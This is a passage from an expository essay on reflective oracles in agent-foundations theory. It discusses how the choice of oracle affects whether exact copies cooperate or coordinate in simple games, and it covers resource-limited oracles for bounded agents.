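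The same learner, playing against the same program, is certain to learn to cooperate in one version of the game but may end up defecting forever in the other. The difference comes from the shared bits, which make a false causal hypothesis fit every observation, as they do for much simpler learners. It does not come from having an exact model of the copy. Sharing bits also requires changing the oracle, because Fallenstein and colleagues define its answers to separate calls as independent.

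### Which oracle, and whose?

Many different oracles are reflective, and the agents' behaviour can depend on which one they have. Suppose two copies each choose 0 or 1, and both get a point if they match. If each chooses 1 with probability $q$, the comparison program also outputs 1 with probability $q$. An oracle can consistently make $q$ equal to 0, 1/2 or 1. The copies always match if $q$ is 0 or 1 but match only half the time if $q$ is 1/2, and their own reasoning does not ensure that they have one of the better oracles.

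If the copies score only when their moves *differ*, the comparison program does the opposite of what the oracle answers, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. This means $q$ has to be 1/2, and the copies succeed half the time. Two distinct players could do better with an oracle that assigned them different moves, but exact copies make the same query, so they always have the same probability of choosing 1.

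The choice of oracle also matters for programs designed to cooperate. Suppose a program uses the oracle to match its opponent's probability of cooperating, $q$. Against its copy, this requires only that $q=q$, which holds for any probability, so an oracle could make both defect. If the program instead cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and matches its opponent otherwise, the requirement becomes $q=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q$. The only solution is $q=1$, so both copies always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only with probability $\varepsilon$. The post *reflective oracles and superationality* describes a similar difficulty with a more elaborate agent. Raising the minimum payoff the agent aims for works against some simple opponents, but it also lets an oracle make both the agent and its copy defect.

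The choice is wider still because an oracle can fill in missing probabilities in different ways. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, is computable with *some* reflective oracle. A reflective agent's hypothesis class therefore depends on its oracle, and its prior weights depend on the universal machine.

All the theorems also assume that every agent uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It is easier to accept for exact copies, because the mechanism that answers an agent's queries could be copied along with the rest of the agent. If two agents that aren't copies have oracles that settle the same undetermined cases differently, each agent may be missing from the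 other's hypothesis class.

Reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge. They expect real systems to need some way of being uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. For bounded agents, the post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes computable oracles that answer questions only about programs with short running times. It suggests that these oracles could probably support a reflective version of AIXI-tl, but doesn't construct one. Such an agent would also defect in a single round against a copy it modelled exactly, if it valued actions as the causal agents in *Reflective Oracles* do.
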